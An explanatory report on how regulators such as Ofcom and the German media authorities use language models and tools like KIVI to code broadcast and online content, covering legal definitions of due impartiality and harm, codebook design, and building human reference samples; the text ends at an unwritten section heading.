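# Valid Measurement When Language Models Code Content for Enforcement

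## What it means to code content for enforcement, and who does it

Content coding means sorting text, speech or film into categories under written rules. Social scientists who study newspapers and broadcasts decide what they want to know, write rules for recognising it, and record a category for each of a few thousand articles or programmes. A regulator does much the same when it checks a broadcaster's output for breaches, but someone may lose money or a licence as a result. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, can now do the reading, and some public bodies and campaign groups have begun to use them for it.

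### From a broadcast to a code

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a radio station deals impartially with political controversy. Impartiality is the construct, the abstract quality the regulator wants to measure. Coders cannot read it directly off a transcript, so the regulator chooses a unit, the stretch of content that receives one code, such as a sentence, a news item or a whole programme. It also writes a codebook, the definitions, rules and examples that tell a coder how to decide. One rule might be "Code 1 if the item deals with a matter of current political dispute and gives only one side's case; otherwise code 0." The coder then assigns each unit a 1 or 0, which is its code.

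These choices affect the results before coding begins. If the law lets a station put the other side's case in a later programme, a coder who works item by item will find many one-sided items that break no rule. Coding a week of output as a single unit avoids this, but a station coded 1 then learns very little about what it did wrong.

A language model can replace the coder while the rest of the procedure stays the same. Software transcribes the broadcast and divides the transcript into units. For each unit, the operator's program gives the model a prompt containing the codebook, the unit, and an instruction to answer with one of the permitted codes and a sentence of explanation. The model might return a 1 and a remark that the item quoted a minister and no opponent, and the program stores both in a table. The model generates the remark as it generates any other text, so a plausible reason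 can accompany a wrong code.

Older methods of automatic coding searched for keywords or trained a classifier, a program that learns a category from thousands of examples that people have already coded. A language model doesn't need those examples, so anyone who can write a codebook can have codes the same day. This also makes it easy to skip having people code a sample, which is the main check on whether the codes are any good.

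Agencies want automatic coding mainly because of volume. The Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia reports in *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech* that KIVI, a search tool shared by the German media regulators, covers more than 10,000 public social media profiles and websites a day. A notification to the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, one of the German state parliaments, adds that potential violations online are increasing and that the tool uses money and staff more efficiently than a manual search. KIVI costs about €900 a month to run, according to the Senat von Berlin's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht* (2026), the Berlin government's reply to a parliamentary question. The overall savings are harder to determine because the regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg, when asked how much staff time checking took before and after KIVI, answered that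 it keeps no record of what individual employees do.

### Three uses, and what an error costs in each

In screening, the codes determine which content people review. Staff who use KIVI examine each suspected breach and send only confirmed cases to the lawyers. French campaigners also screen when they use a model to look for climate misinformation on television and radio. A missed breach is more serious than a false flag, which takes a reviewer only a few minutes to check, and nobody notices the missed breach because reviewers see only what the tool flags. Staff in North Rhine-Westphalia return unconfirmed cases to KIVI so that it can learn from its mistakes, which should reduce false flags but can't address the breaches it never found.

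A person whose post a tool has wrongly flagged has more at stake if the flag is passed on beyond the reviewers. *Landesmedienanstalten durchsuchen Internet mit KI-Tool und leiten Ergebnisse an den Verfassungsschutz weiter* (Wagner, 2026), a parliamentary question by a member of the right-wing party AfD, relayed press reports that regulators had shared KIVI findings with the domestic intelligence services. Thuringia's government flatly denied any such exchange in *KIVI und der Verfassungsschutz* (Thüringer Landtag, 2026). By Wagner's account of the press reports, Bavaria's interior ministry spoke of an exchange of information "as occasion arises" between the state's intelligence service and its regulator.

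An aggregate finding is an estimate of how common something is, such as that 4 per cent of a station's political items gave only one side, or that a broadcaster's coverage tilted further this year than last. Single mistakes matter less here because they can cancel. A model that wrongly flags 40 items and misses 40 others gets the total right while miscoding 80 items. Mistakes don't cancel when they lean one way, as they would if a model kept mistaking a reporter's quotation of abuse for abuse. A bigger sample then makes the wrong figure look more reliable. An adverse finding harms the reputation of a whole organisation, as it did when the lawyer Trevor Asserson's 2024 report used ChatGPT to count breaches in the BBC's coverage of the war in Gaza.

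Screening results are a poor basis for aggregate findings. When KIVI detects suspicious content on a website, it goes on to search the pages that the site links to, which the notification to the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag calls the snowball principle. This is a sensible way to find violations, but the pages searched come disproportionately from links on suspicious sites, so the share of them in breach is almost useless for estimating the share across the web.

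An individual finding holds that a particular item broke a rule, so errors on different items do not cancel out. A wrong 1 may cost a named broadcaster a fine, and a wrong 0 leaves someone with a good complaint without a remedy. American officials were making individual findings in 2025 when they put descriptions of humanities grants to ChatGPT before cancelling the grants. The party that loses will also want reasons. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, says that an AI agent moderating posts for an online platform may apply the rules too broadly, and that the platform may then struggle to justify what the agent removed.

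The same table of codes can serve all three purposes, and nothing in the table shows which of them it is good enough for. An agency can move from screening to making individual findings without deciding to, because its reviewers get used to agreeing with the flags.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same result, while validity is the degree to which the codes reflect the construct. If a woman who weighs 70 kilos steps on a bathroom scale five times and it shows 72 each time, the scale is perfectly reliable but wrong. A second scale that shows 68, 71, 70, 73 and 68 is much less reliable, although its average is correct.

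A scale that always reads two kilos heavy will still correctly show that a boxer has lost three kilos. But if she weighs 70 kilos, it will read 72, and the organisers will wrongly turn her away from a class with a limit of 71. Similarly, a model that overflags slightly and by a steady amount may be good enough for measuring a trend over several years but misjudge a single programme near the threshold.

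With language models, it is easy to confuse reliability with validity because reliability is so easy to demonstrate. An operator can run the same prompt twice over the same thousand items, find that the codes match nearly every time, and report a high agreement rate, but that rate measures only the model's consistency. Checking whether a scale is valid requires a known weight, and there is no equivalent for harm or impartiality. These are contested constructs, meaning that informed people dispute what the words cover. The nearest substitute for a known weight is a set of careful human decisions that are themselves open to argument.

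### Who does it now

On 4 June 2026 Ofcom published its approach to AI for the coming year. Its table of planned work lists, under broadcasting and media, a pilot of language models "to analyse content at scale". The pilot will analyse news content, and will separately analyse online content to support Ofcom's work on prominence, meaning how easily viewers can find the public service broadcasters among other content on their screens.

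Ofcom says the purpose is to explore whether the models can "support our regulatory functions", which leaves all three uses open. It does not say in the document whether the output will inform decisions about whether a broadcaster breached the rules. RadioToday, in *Ofcom to test AI on broadcast news*, told stations that the regulator might put their scripts, transcripts and online articles through a model. That is a reasonable guess, but the examples are the outlet's own. No results of the pilot appear to have become public by the start of December 2026. Ofcom says in the same document that it usually experiments with internal AI "in small pockets" before any wider use, so a long silence would not be surprising.

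Outsiders have had little success in finding out more. On 1 May 2026 somebody used the Freedom of Information Act to ask which AI tools Ofcom uses or is testing, who supplies them, what they do and what they cost. The request also asked whether AI had helped draft or check any published decision, and whether Ofcom has a policy of telling the companies it regulates when that happens. On 14 May Ofcom refused the whole request on grounds of cost (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). The law lets an authority refuse when finding the information would cost more than a set limit, which for Ofcom is £450, or 18 hours of work at £25 an hour. Ofcom argued that the request covered every program with some AI embedded in it, and invited a narrower one.

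The requester had defined AI to include "any other algorithmic tools", which would cover a great deal of ordinary office software, so the refusal is not evidence of concealment. But the refusal also covered the questions about published decisions and disclosure, the ones a broadcaster facing an investigation would most want answered. Three weeks later the news pilot appeared in Ofcom's plan.

The BBC, whose news output has been attacked for bias, may soon code its own content. In May 2026, on his second day as director general, Matt Brittin told staff that the corporation was exploring a "sat nav around bias". Broadcast's *New DG tells staff he will build a 'sat nav around bias'* reported that the technology would analyse news and other content for patterns and count how often certain words or types of contributor appear. Brittin gave no details of how the BBC would build or use it. Under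 the plan, the BBC would produce aggregate findings about itself, based on things that a machine can count very reliably. Whether word counts measure bias is a question of validity, and there is no agreed standard of bias to compare them with.

Ofcom belongs to EPRA, a network of more than 50 European audiovisual regulators, and takes part in an AI roundtable where members compare their experience of AI tools in broadcasting regulation. All 14 German media authorities now use KIVI, a tool that the Berlin company Condat began developing in 2020, to look for hate speech, depictions of violence, pornography and other content harmful to minors. EPRA's German members have disclosed a fair amount about KIVI, much of it in response to questions from state parliaments.

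The Thüringer Landtag's *Thüringer Landesmedienanstalt und Nutzung von KIVI* (2026), another set of government answers, describes KIVI as a keyword search that uses Amazon's Rekognition service to analyse images, and states that people make every legal assessment. From its published descriptions, KIVI does not seem to be a language model that applies a codebook. The Senat von Berlin explained that the regulators maintain the keyword lists and keep them secret so that providers cannot tailor their pages to escape them. This is a fair reason, but it prevents outsiders from examining the lists, which do part of the codebook's job. The tool is also changing. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Beschluss der 42. Sitzung der Medienkommission* (2026) records that in January 2026 the supervisory commission in North Rhine-Westphalia approved a contract for its further development.

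Six years on, the public figures do not show how often KIVI is right. Wagner's question cites the association of media authorities for about 130,840 potential violations found so far. Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2025), the North Rhine-Westphalian authority, counts more than 11,600 violations that it has checked and reported to the federal criminal police since 2021. These counts cannot be compared to work out KIVI's accuracy, because the first covers the whole country and the second a single authority, and because a confirmed breach of media law need not be reported to the police. A member of the Berlin parliament asked the regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg how many of KIVI's finds its staff had confirmed, by year and type of offence. The regulator replied that it keeps no such breakdown.

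That may have to change under a treaty the German states have drafted. The Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) contains the draft, which has a new section on technical tools in media supervision. It would let the regulators scan text, images, sound and video, including material behind access restrictions, which KIVI does not currently cover. A person would have to check each flag without delay, and the regulators would have to delete the personal data if the suspicion was not confirmed, or after 30 days if nobody had checked. They would have to validate the tool before they use it and regularly afterwards, and publish its main results every year. A regulator that acts against a provider would have to tell the provider that it used such a tool. The draft also sets a general ceiling of €1.5 million on fines for breaches of the media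 treaty. The heads of the state governments agreed on the text in June 2026 and intend to sign it by January 2027.

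## Turn the legal word into rules a coder can apply

Regulators who must validate a coding tool before using it, as the German draft treaty would require, must first write down what the tool should find. Legislation seldom does this for them. For example, Parliament can require "due impartiality", but a coder has to decide whether a particular phone-in, where six of seven callers attacked the same tax, meets that standard, and enter 1 or 0.

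### From a word to a score

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier divided measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. For impartiality, it includes neutrality, fairness, equal time and keeping one's opinions to oneself. These can conflict. For example, a presenter who gives an astronomer and an astrologer ten minutes each treats them equally but is hardly fair to the audience. The systematised concept is the single definition an investigator adopts for the task. Indicators are observable signs of that concept, such as whether anybody in a programme argued against the minister. Scores are the values coders record, such as 1 or 0 for each programme.

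A codebook covers the middle two levels, because it contains both the definition and the rules for identifying cases that meet it. Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, trace coding errors to two sources. In a scoring error, the coder misapplies a clear codebook. In a conceptualisation error, the codebook leaves something out, so a coder who follows it perfectly still records the wrong value. For example, if a political scientist wants to study peaceful protest but the codebook doesn't mention violence, a coder who marks a riot as a protest has followed the codebook correctly.

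Social scientists can choose their own definitions. Halterman and Keith compare four codebooks that researchers use to code protest. ACLED, a dataset on political violence, requires at least three people who gather in person and do not use violence themselves. ACE, an older scheme for extracting events from text, requires "a large number of people" and counts riots. CAMEO treats violent protest as a subclass and also includes hunger strikes, while the Crowd Counting Consortium sets no minimum size. ACLED's definition is about 40 words long, and CAMEO's is more than 700. A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows can therefore count as a protest in one dataset and not in another without either dataset being wrong.

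A regulator has much less freedom to choose its definition, which comes from statute, its published code and the courts. If it codes content using a definition that a court later rejects, the results are useless for enforcement, however accurately the coders applied the definition.

### A word people will go on disputing

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, are essentially contested, meaning that people who understand them perfectly well will never stop disputing how to apply them. These are terms of praise for things with several parts, which people weigh differently. Gallie imagined a sport in which teams play in different styles and the title of champion goes to whoever plays best, with no points to settle it. Each team's supporters have reasons for their choice, know that the others disagree, and keep trying to win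 them over. Unlike simple confusion about a word, such a dispute can't be settled with a dictionary.

People disagree about what should count as impartial, so a coder cannot find out whether a programme was impartial in the everyday sense by reading the transcript more carefully. Someone with authority must choose one definition for the codebook. If a coder then follows the codebook every time, that shows only that the definition is workable, and it gives a critic who prefers another definition no reason to accept this one.

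A legal definition narrows the dispute over what "impartial" means but doesn't end it. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires "an appropriately wide range of significant views" on major controversies, and people can still disagree about "appropriately" and "significant". They were doing so in the autumn of 2026, when an MP suggested to Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, that the regulator was too lenient with the news channel GB News. He replied that two prominent critics should set up a left-wing version of it. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, takes the exchange as a sign that Ofcom misunderstands the law. The remark may have been only a retort, but taken at face value it suggests that rival channels can balance one another, whereas Barnett's side wants each channel to be impartial by itself.

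RT, the Russian state-funded channel, argued in a court appeal that its viewers already knew what everyone else thought and came to it for the Russian perspective. According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom had refused to count the dominant narrative in other media toward due impartiality, because a broadcaster cannot supply it "only by implicit means". RT lost the appeal, so a codebook for British broadcasting can tell coders to ignore what other outlets carried.

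### What "due" adds

Ofcom defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". The impartiality required may vary with the subject, the type of programme and channel, what the audience is likely to expect, and how far the broadcaster has signalled its approach in advance. Outside news programmes, presenters may give their own opinions on political controversies if alternative views are adequately represented.

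The qualification dates back at least to the Broadcasting Act 1990, which required the rules to make clear that a broadcaster could be duly impartial without "absolute neutrality on every issue" or detachment from basic democratic values. A presenter can therefore assume that elections should be free without having to find somebody who disagrees. In a letter to the Daily Telegraph, Ofcom wrote that due impartiality is not "a mathematical construct" that gives each opposing view equal airtime.

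Each party's share of speaking time is useful only as one sign among several. A program can count the minutes very reliably, but a 70:30 split may be proper in an interview where the presenter questions a minister hard. A transcript also leaves out much of what makes impartiality "due", such as the type of channel, what its audience expects, and whether the announcer introduced the programme as a personal view. Unless the operator supplies these facts with each item, the model will guess them or ignore them.

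### How much output one judgement covers

The choice of unit is a legal matter as well as a practical one. Ofcom's rules set different units for different services and subjects.

| Rule | Where it applies | What Ofcom judges |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Political controversy and current public policy, on television, national radio and the BBC | One programme, or a series of programmes taken as a whole |
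| 5.11 and 5.12 | Major controversies and major policy, on the same services | Each programme, or clearly linked and timely programmes |
| 5.13 | Political controversy and current public policy, on local and community radio outside the BBC | All the station's programmes on the same or related issues within an appropriate period |

A series here means two or more editorially linked programmes on the same service that deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period and for a similar audience. Ofcom's examples include a drama followed by a debate about the drama. The same monologue could therefore need an answer within the hour on national television but none for some time on a community radio station, where the test is whether one side has had undue prominence overall.

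A High Court ruling of 4 December 2026 shows what this means for a coder. In February 2024, GB News broadcast an hour of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answering questions from a studio audience. Ofcom found that he had a "mostly uncontested platform" and fined the channel £100,000. GB News argued that the programme was to be the first in a series with different party leaders, and that Labour had put its participation on hold once Ofcom announced an investigation. Mrs Justice Collins Rice upheld the fine. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) quotes her as saying, "There was no plan B." GB News is considering an appeal.

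So the case depended partly on programmes the channel never broadcast. If it had followed Sunak's programme with a clearly linked and timely hour with the Labour leader, the legal answer might well have been different. But the transcript of the first programme would have been the same, so a coder reading only that transcript could not distinguish the two situations.

Codes for single sentences are even further from the legal question. Suppose a model correctly labels each of a programme's 600 sentences as favourable to the government, hostile to it or neither. Somebody still has to decide how many hostile sentences balance a favourable one, which Ofcom has said need not be equal shares, and look for linked programmes. Codes for single articles in a long run of coverage have the same limitation. Sentence codes can help reviewers find the passages that matter, but adding them up does not produce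 a finding on due impartiality.

Whole programmes are a better unit. In *GB News seems to have become Reform TV*, Rusbridger (2026) describes recruiting 20 experienced journalists to watch 15 hours of the channel's prime-time output and rate each programme. This comes close to the legal unit for major controversies, though a broadcaster could still reply that a linked programme supplied the missing view. The unit also affects how much a coder can rely on other people's tests of a model. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tried six models on four political science tasks, with units ranging from single sentences to full speeches, and the best model varied by task. A model's record on sentences may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on hour-long programmes.

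### When the category decides the case

An earlier case between the same parties depended on the kind of programme involved. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, presented *State of the Nation* on GB News. In May 2023 he read out the verdict in a civil trial against Donald Trump as it came in. The following month he interviewed a GB News correspondent live in Nottingham after three people had been stabbed to death. Rule 5.3 bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters "in any news programmes" unless there is an exceptional editorial justification. In *Politicians acting as newsreaders, news interviewers or news reporters* (2024), Ofcom found that both broadcasts broke that rule and also Rule 5.1, which requires due impartiality of news "in whatever form".

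GB News replied that this was a current affairs programme. Ofcom's lawyers told the court that a newsreader is anyone who "reads content that is news", The Independent reported. In February 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that a programme cannot be both news and current affairs, and that this one was current affairs, so Rule 5.3 did not apply. On Rule 5.1 she found that a politician's presence is relevant but not decisive, because due impartiality depends on the full context. She quashed both decisions, the first time Ofcom had lost such a case, according to CMS's *OFCOM decisions quashed following GB News' judicial review*. Ofcom then removed the decisions from the channel's compliance record and dropped six open investigations into politicians as presenters (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules*).

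If Ofcom had given a model the instruction "Code 1 if a serving politician reads or reports news," the model would have returned 1 for both broadcasts. Any human coder would have agreed, and so would the judge, since nobody disputed that Rees-Mogg had read out news. The findings would still have been unlawful despite this perfect agreement. Because the mistake was in the definition, it undermined the open investigations as well as the two decisions under challenge.

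Ofcom's later guidance treats the presenter's job differently. Advanced Television's *Ofcom updates guidance on politicians presenting news* reports that if an MP presents news in a programme that is not a news programme, Ofcom will probably count the presenter's job as relevant, along with the subject of the news and the MP's political position on it. In Adcock and Collier's terms, being a politician is now an indicator rather than part of the definition.

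A codebook needs rules for what counts as "news". Press Gazette reported that during the consultation the owner of Talksport, Times Radio and Virgin Radio UK asked whether football scores, a travel update or a music station's announcement of a musician's death would count. Under Rule 5.1, a coder has to decide this before judging impartiality.

### Harm as a type of content, a risk and an effect

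"Harm" covers at least three different things, and coders need to know which of them they are recording.

Harm can mean a type of content. The Online Safety Act 2023 lists kinds of material that online services must keep away from children, including pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A coder can compare a post with that description whether or not anyone has suffered from seeing it.

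Harm can also mean a risk. The same Act covers unlisted kinds of content that present a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children in the United Kingdom. This test depends on probabilities and numbers of people, so a coder would need to know who sees the content and how it tends to affect them. Similarly, the Broadcasting Code requires adequate protection for the public from harmful or offensive material, and Ofcom considers the hour of broadcast, the likely audience and how much harm such material is likely to cause.

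Finally, harm can mean an actual effect on a person. The Act defines the word as physical or psychological harm. Evidence for it comes from victims, doctors and surveys, and nobody can code it from a transcript.

A woman recovering from anorexia might post a video listing what she used to eat in a day. She encourages nothing, so on most readings the video falls outside the listed type. It may still put some viewers at risk, because they could treat her list as a target. Whether it has hurt anyone depends on what happened to those viewers. A model's answer of "harmful: yes" could mean that the video fits the listed type, puts viewers at risk, or has hurt someone, and the woman can't contest the label without knowing which.

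Harm also overlaps with impartiality. In November 2026 the High Court allowed the campaign group Good Law Project to challenge Ofcom's refusal to investigate the channel TalkTV over its coverage of transgender people. According to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), the group will argue that the channel failed to protect viewers from harmful or offensive material, that it misrepresented a Supreme Court ruling, and that it let presenters repeat their views so often that it was no longer duly impartial. Permission means only that the judge thought these points arguable. A codebook with one code for "harmful" would lump the three complaints together, although each falls under a different rule and needs different evidence, and the complaint about repetition can be assessed only across many programmes.

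### What happens when nobody defines the word

When instructions are vague, human coders ask questions in pilot rounds, such as whether strikes count as protests or how many people must turn up, and the researcher has to decide. Halterman and Keith argue that language models have removed this check. A model told to "Classify as protest: yes/no" returns a plausible answer for every item, so the researcher can skip those decisions. Ziems and colleagues, for example, left most of the category definitions out of their prompts in a 2024 comparison across 25 social science benchmarks. American officials likewise asked ChatGPT about "DEI" without defining it.

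Halterman and Keith ran simulations, without real text or a real model, to find out whether anything done afterwards can repair the damage. They generated 10,000 documents at a time, each known to be a peaceful protest, a violent event or neither. Peaceful protest raised an outcome, such as the opposition's vote share, by 1 unit, and violence lowered it by 5.

The simulation varied the codebook, which either excluded violent events or did not mention them, and the model's random error rate, which ran from 20 per cent down towards zero. Experts using the same codebook as the model coded 1,000 of the documents without error. A statistical method then used the experts' codes to correct the model's. The procedure ran 250 times with fresh random draws.

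With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates centred on the true effect of 1, and a more accurate model made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, they missed the true effect at every error rate, because the correction pulls the model's results towards the experts', and the experts had marked riots as protests too.

The size of the bias is harder to determine. Halterman and Keith plot it without giving a figure, and the plot does not fit the parameters they state. On those parameters, 14.4 per cent of documents are peaceful protests and 5 per cent are violent events, so 25.7 per cent of the documents coded as protests under the incomplete codebook are violent. The estimated effect should then be 0.743 × 1 + 0.257 × (−5), or about −0.54, which would make a helpful effect look damaging, but the plot's scale runs only from 0.6 to 1.2. The simulations are therefore good evidence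 that the bias survives correction but poor evidence of its size. In real data, the size would depend on how common the omitted feature is and how much it changes the effect.

A simple count is also wrong. With the same parameters, the incomplete codebook gives a protest share of 19.4 per cent of documents, when the true share is 14.4 per cent. A regulator whose codebook omitted linked programmes would have the same problem. Its model would flag the first half of every balanced pair, its experts would agree, and the methods for correcting counts would still give the inflated total.

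Halterman and Keith limit their argument to tasks where a full codebook gives every document one right answer, which excludes interpretive tasks. Due impartiality is at best a borderline case. The warning still holds, but the remedy is harder to apply. They suggest two tests of whether a codebook is complete. It should address every feature that specialists consider relevant, and two experts working separately with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. An agency can take most of the relevant features from its own rules and past decisions, but on a contested concept it may never pass the agreement test.

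Adding rules also makes the prompt longer, and models have tended to do worse with longer prompts. There is also some evidence that a definition in the prompt does not always override the meaning of a word that a model learned in training. A model told what "due impartiality" means in law may still partly apply the everyday idea of balance.

### A worked entry

The invented entry below covers one indicator of due impartiality on television. It stays deliberately short of the legal question.

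| Field | Instruction to the coder |
|---|---|
| Name | Unanswered view |
| Unit | One complete programme, with its channel, title, date and opening announcement |
| Definition | Somebody argues for a position on a matter of political controversy or current public policy, and nobody in the programme puts or fairly summarises a significant opposing position. Code 1 if so, 0 if not. |
| Include | Programmes where the presenter is the one arguing. Programmes that mention the opposing position only to misstate or ridicule it. |
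| Exclude | Programmes that report what a politician said without arguing for it. Programmes where the presenter puts the opposing case in questions to the guest. |
| Borderline example | A party leader takes an audience's questions for an hour. Several people complain about hospital waiting lists, and nobody mentions what another party would do. Code 1, because a complaint about results is not an opposing position. |
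| Insufficient context | Code 9 if the transcript has gaps, does not identify the speakers, or depends on pictures that could change the code. Also code 9 if you cannot tell whether the topic was in dispute on that date. Do not use 9 just because the case is hard. |
| Also record | Any linked programme that the broadcaster announced on air |

Under this entry, a 1 means that a view went unanswered within one programme. A reviewer must still look for linked programmes, decide whether the controversy is a major one, and consider what is due from this kind of programme. Reasonable people could reject the ruling on the borderline example, since a voter's anger about waiting lists is a kind of challenge. Because the ruling is written down, a broadcaster can dispute it directly.

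The 9 gives the coder an alternative to guessing. Halterman and Keith suspect that prompts that require a label make it harder for a model to signal that something is unclear. The agency should report the 9s separately, because counting them as 0s would hide possible breaches and counting them as 1s would mean accusing broadcasters based on bad transcripts. If a fifth of programmes come back as 9, the agency should improve its transcripts before looking for a better model.

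Entries like this are rarely right on the first attempt. For one task, McLaren and colleagues took the codebook's examples from rounds of trial coding, choosing cases that resolved recurring disagreements between human coders. They then froze the text, and they advise others to do the same before comparing models. An enforcement agency has another reason to freeze the text early, because if officials can reword the definition after seeing which broadcasters it catches, those broadcasters will suspect them of having done so.

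## Build the human reference standard

Once an agency has frozen its codebook, people need to apply it to a sample of the content so that the agency can measure how far the model's codes differ from theirs. Even a small sample can help. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested how often a regression run on coded texts finds an effect that isn't there. The conventional limit is 5 per cent. With a model's codes alone, the rate was 30 to 38 per cent. Adding 100 human codes, with a suitable statistical correction, brought it down to 5 per cent. With 1,000 human codes, using those codes alone gave the best balance between false alarms and missed effects.

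### Agreement with people and agreement with the truth

Some coding tasks have an answer that doesn't depend on the coders. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, asked GPT-4 to name a politician's party from a single tweet. The model was right 93.4 per cent of the time for American politicians and did better than the human coders. Törnberg could check both against public records of each politician's party.

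*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) distinguishes true agreement, the probability that the model's code matches the correct one, from reference agreement, the probability that it matches the human one. An agency can observe only reference agreement, because there is no record of which programmes were duly impartial. If the human coders are right about 90 items in 100, a model that is right about all 100 will match them on 90, while a model that repeats every human mistake will match them on all 100 and look better.

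When a construct is contested, it isn't obvious which code is right. For enforcement, a workable definition of the right code is the one the responsible body would give if it applied the codebook with all the facts and enough time. Coders may miss it through haste or ignorance, and we can call those codes wrong without committing to a neutral definition of impartiality.

### Experts, trained coders or crowd workers

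*LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of coder on 210 Spanish news articles about municipal debt. The questions included whether an article criticised the municipal government, who made the criticism and whom it was aimed at. To build the reference, one author coded every article, a second author or a trained assistant coded it again, and the authors resolved the differences through discussion. The two initial codings matched on 82 to 91 per cent of articles, depending on the question. For articles that contained criticism, they matched on its source and its target only 73 per cent of the time.

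The researchers then gave the articles to 146 students at a Spanish university and to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, none newer than mid-2024. All four models came closer to the expert codes than the students did on all five tasks, though the weakest model's lead on one task was too small to be reliable. Two students who read the same article agreed only 58 per cent of the time on whether it criticised the municipality. Bermejo and colleagues compare this unfairly with 97 to 100 per cent for the models, because the student figure measures agreement between two people and the model figure measures one model's agreement with itself.

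If the researchers had used the students as the reference, they would have counted many of the students' mistakes as model errors. Outsourced coders are therefore a poor reference for questions that require background knowledge, such as which party runs a town. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen 2026) cites an estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of paid crowd workers use language models to do the work. When they do, the agency would be comparing one model with another.

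Experts can also differ systematically from everyone else. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. An in-house safety expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the label. A crowd of 104 Americans of varied age and ethnicity also rated every conversation. In 30 per cent of conversations the expert said unsafe and the crowd's majority said safe, and in 4 per cent it was the other way round. A report based on the expert labels would therefore show 26 percentage points more unsafe conversations than one based on the crowd's ratings.

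Whether to use specialists or a varied panel depends on the rule. People who know the Broadcasting Code are best placed to judge whether a linked programme supplied a missing view. How offensive an audience would find a joke depends partly on the audience, so a varied panel is a better choice for that question than six specialists.

### How many coders, and when they may talk

Research studies commonly use three coders per item. Three are enough when nearly all qualified coders would agree, but when coders are divided, the result depends largely on which three are chosen. The table shows how often a randomly chosen panel would call an item a breach by majority vote when most qualified coders would not.

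| Share of all qualified coders who would say "breach" | 3 coders | 5 coders | 25 coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 2% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |

Going from three coders to five helps little with the most difficult items. It is usually better to have three people code every item and send the ones they disagree on to a larger group.

Coders should label posts independently before discussing them. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a project in which pairs of people who knew Myanmar's politics labelled the same 100 posts a day without seeing each other's answers. Over four rounds, their average agreement rose from 68.75 to 93 per cent. They may have learned the rules or only each other's habits. An agency can check by having a trained coder who took no part in the discussions label the same posts.

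The agency should store each coder's first answer before any discussion, because the most senior person's view may prevail afterwards. Coders also shouldn't see the model's answer, since it can influence theirs. In the Spanish study, the second coder seems to have received the article together with the first coder's answers, so the 82 to 91 per cent may be a little too high.

Giving coders some items twice, a few weeks apart, also helps distinguish those who consistently hold an unusual view from those whose inconsistent judgments add noise. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking self-consistency for subjective tasks, where coders can reasonably disagree with one another but should each judge the same item the same way both times.

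### Finding enough breaches to code

A random sample represents the content fairly but may contain almost no breaches. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three trained native speakers coded each of 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across languages, 0.29 per cent were hateful. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 tweets would contain about three hateful ones, far too few to estimate how many a model misses.

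The remedy is to oversample likely breaches. In the same data, about half of the hateful tweets fell in the 3.2 per cent that the best classifier for each language scored highest. At those rates, 1,000 tweets from the top slice would include roughly 45 hateful ones, and 1,000 from the rest would include one or two. The agency still needs to sample the rest, because it contains the other half of the hateful tweets. If the agency codes only what the model flagged, it can estimate precision, the share of flags that are breaches, but not recall, the share of breaches that the model flags.

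If the reference sample oversamples likely breaches, its results need to be weighted. When coders examine one in 4 of the items flagged as likely breaches and one in 200 of the others, each breach they find in the first group stands for 4 and each in the second for 200. Without the weights, breaches will look far more common than they are. It is safer to flag items using complaints, keywords or a different model than the one under test, so that the tested model's blind spots don't shape the sample. Coders should not know which group an item came from, because they may find a breach where they expect one.

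### Coders' politics

For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were, and then asked about their beliefs. For the anti-Black posts, the correlation between being conservative and rating a post as racist was −0.44. Squaring this shows that about 19 per cent of the variation in ratings was associated with politics. For a scale of racist beliefs, the correlation was −0.57, or about 33 per cent of the variation. Black participants rated these posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5).

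More conservative raters also found posts in African American English more offensive. A coder's politics can therefore make them lenient about one kind of post and strict about another, so an agency can't fix this by adjusting all of that coder's scores up or down. A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, found similar but weaker patterns for the anti-Black posts.

Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for people's opinions and gave them no definition of racism. A codebook should narrow the differences between coders, though it probably won't remove them. These differences also vary by task. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between coders, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that demographic traits don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, and that adding these traits to a model may help little.

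These studies measured offence rather than impartiality, but a coder's politics seem at least as likely to matter when the question is whether a programme favoured the government. An agency can assign coders with different politics to each item, record how they describe their own politics, and publish whether the groups' codes differ. A broadcaster could reasonably ask for the same information about the 20 journalists Rusbridger recruited to rate GB News.

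### Is disagreement an error or a finding?

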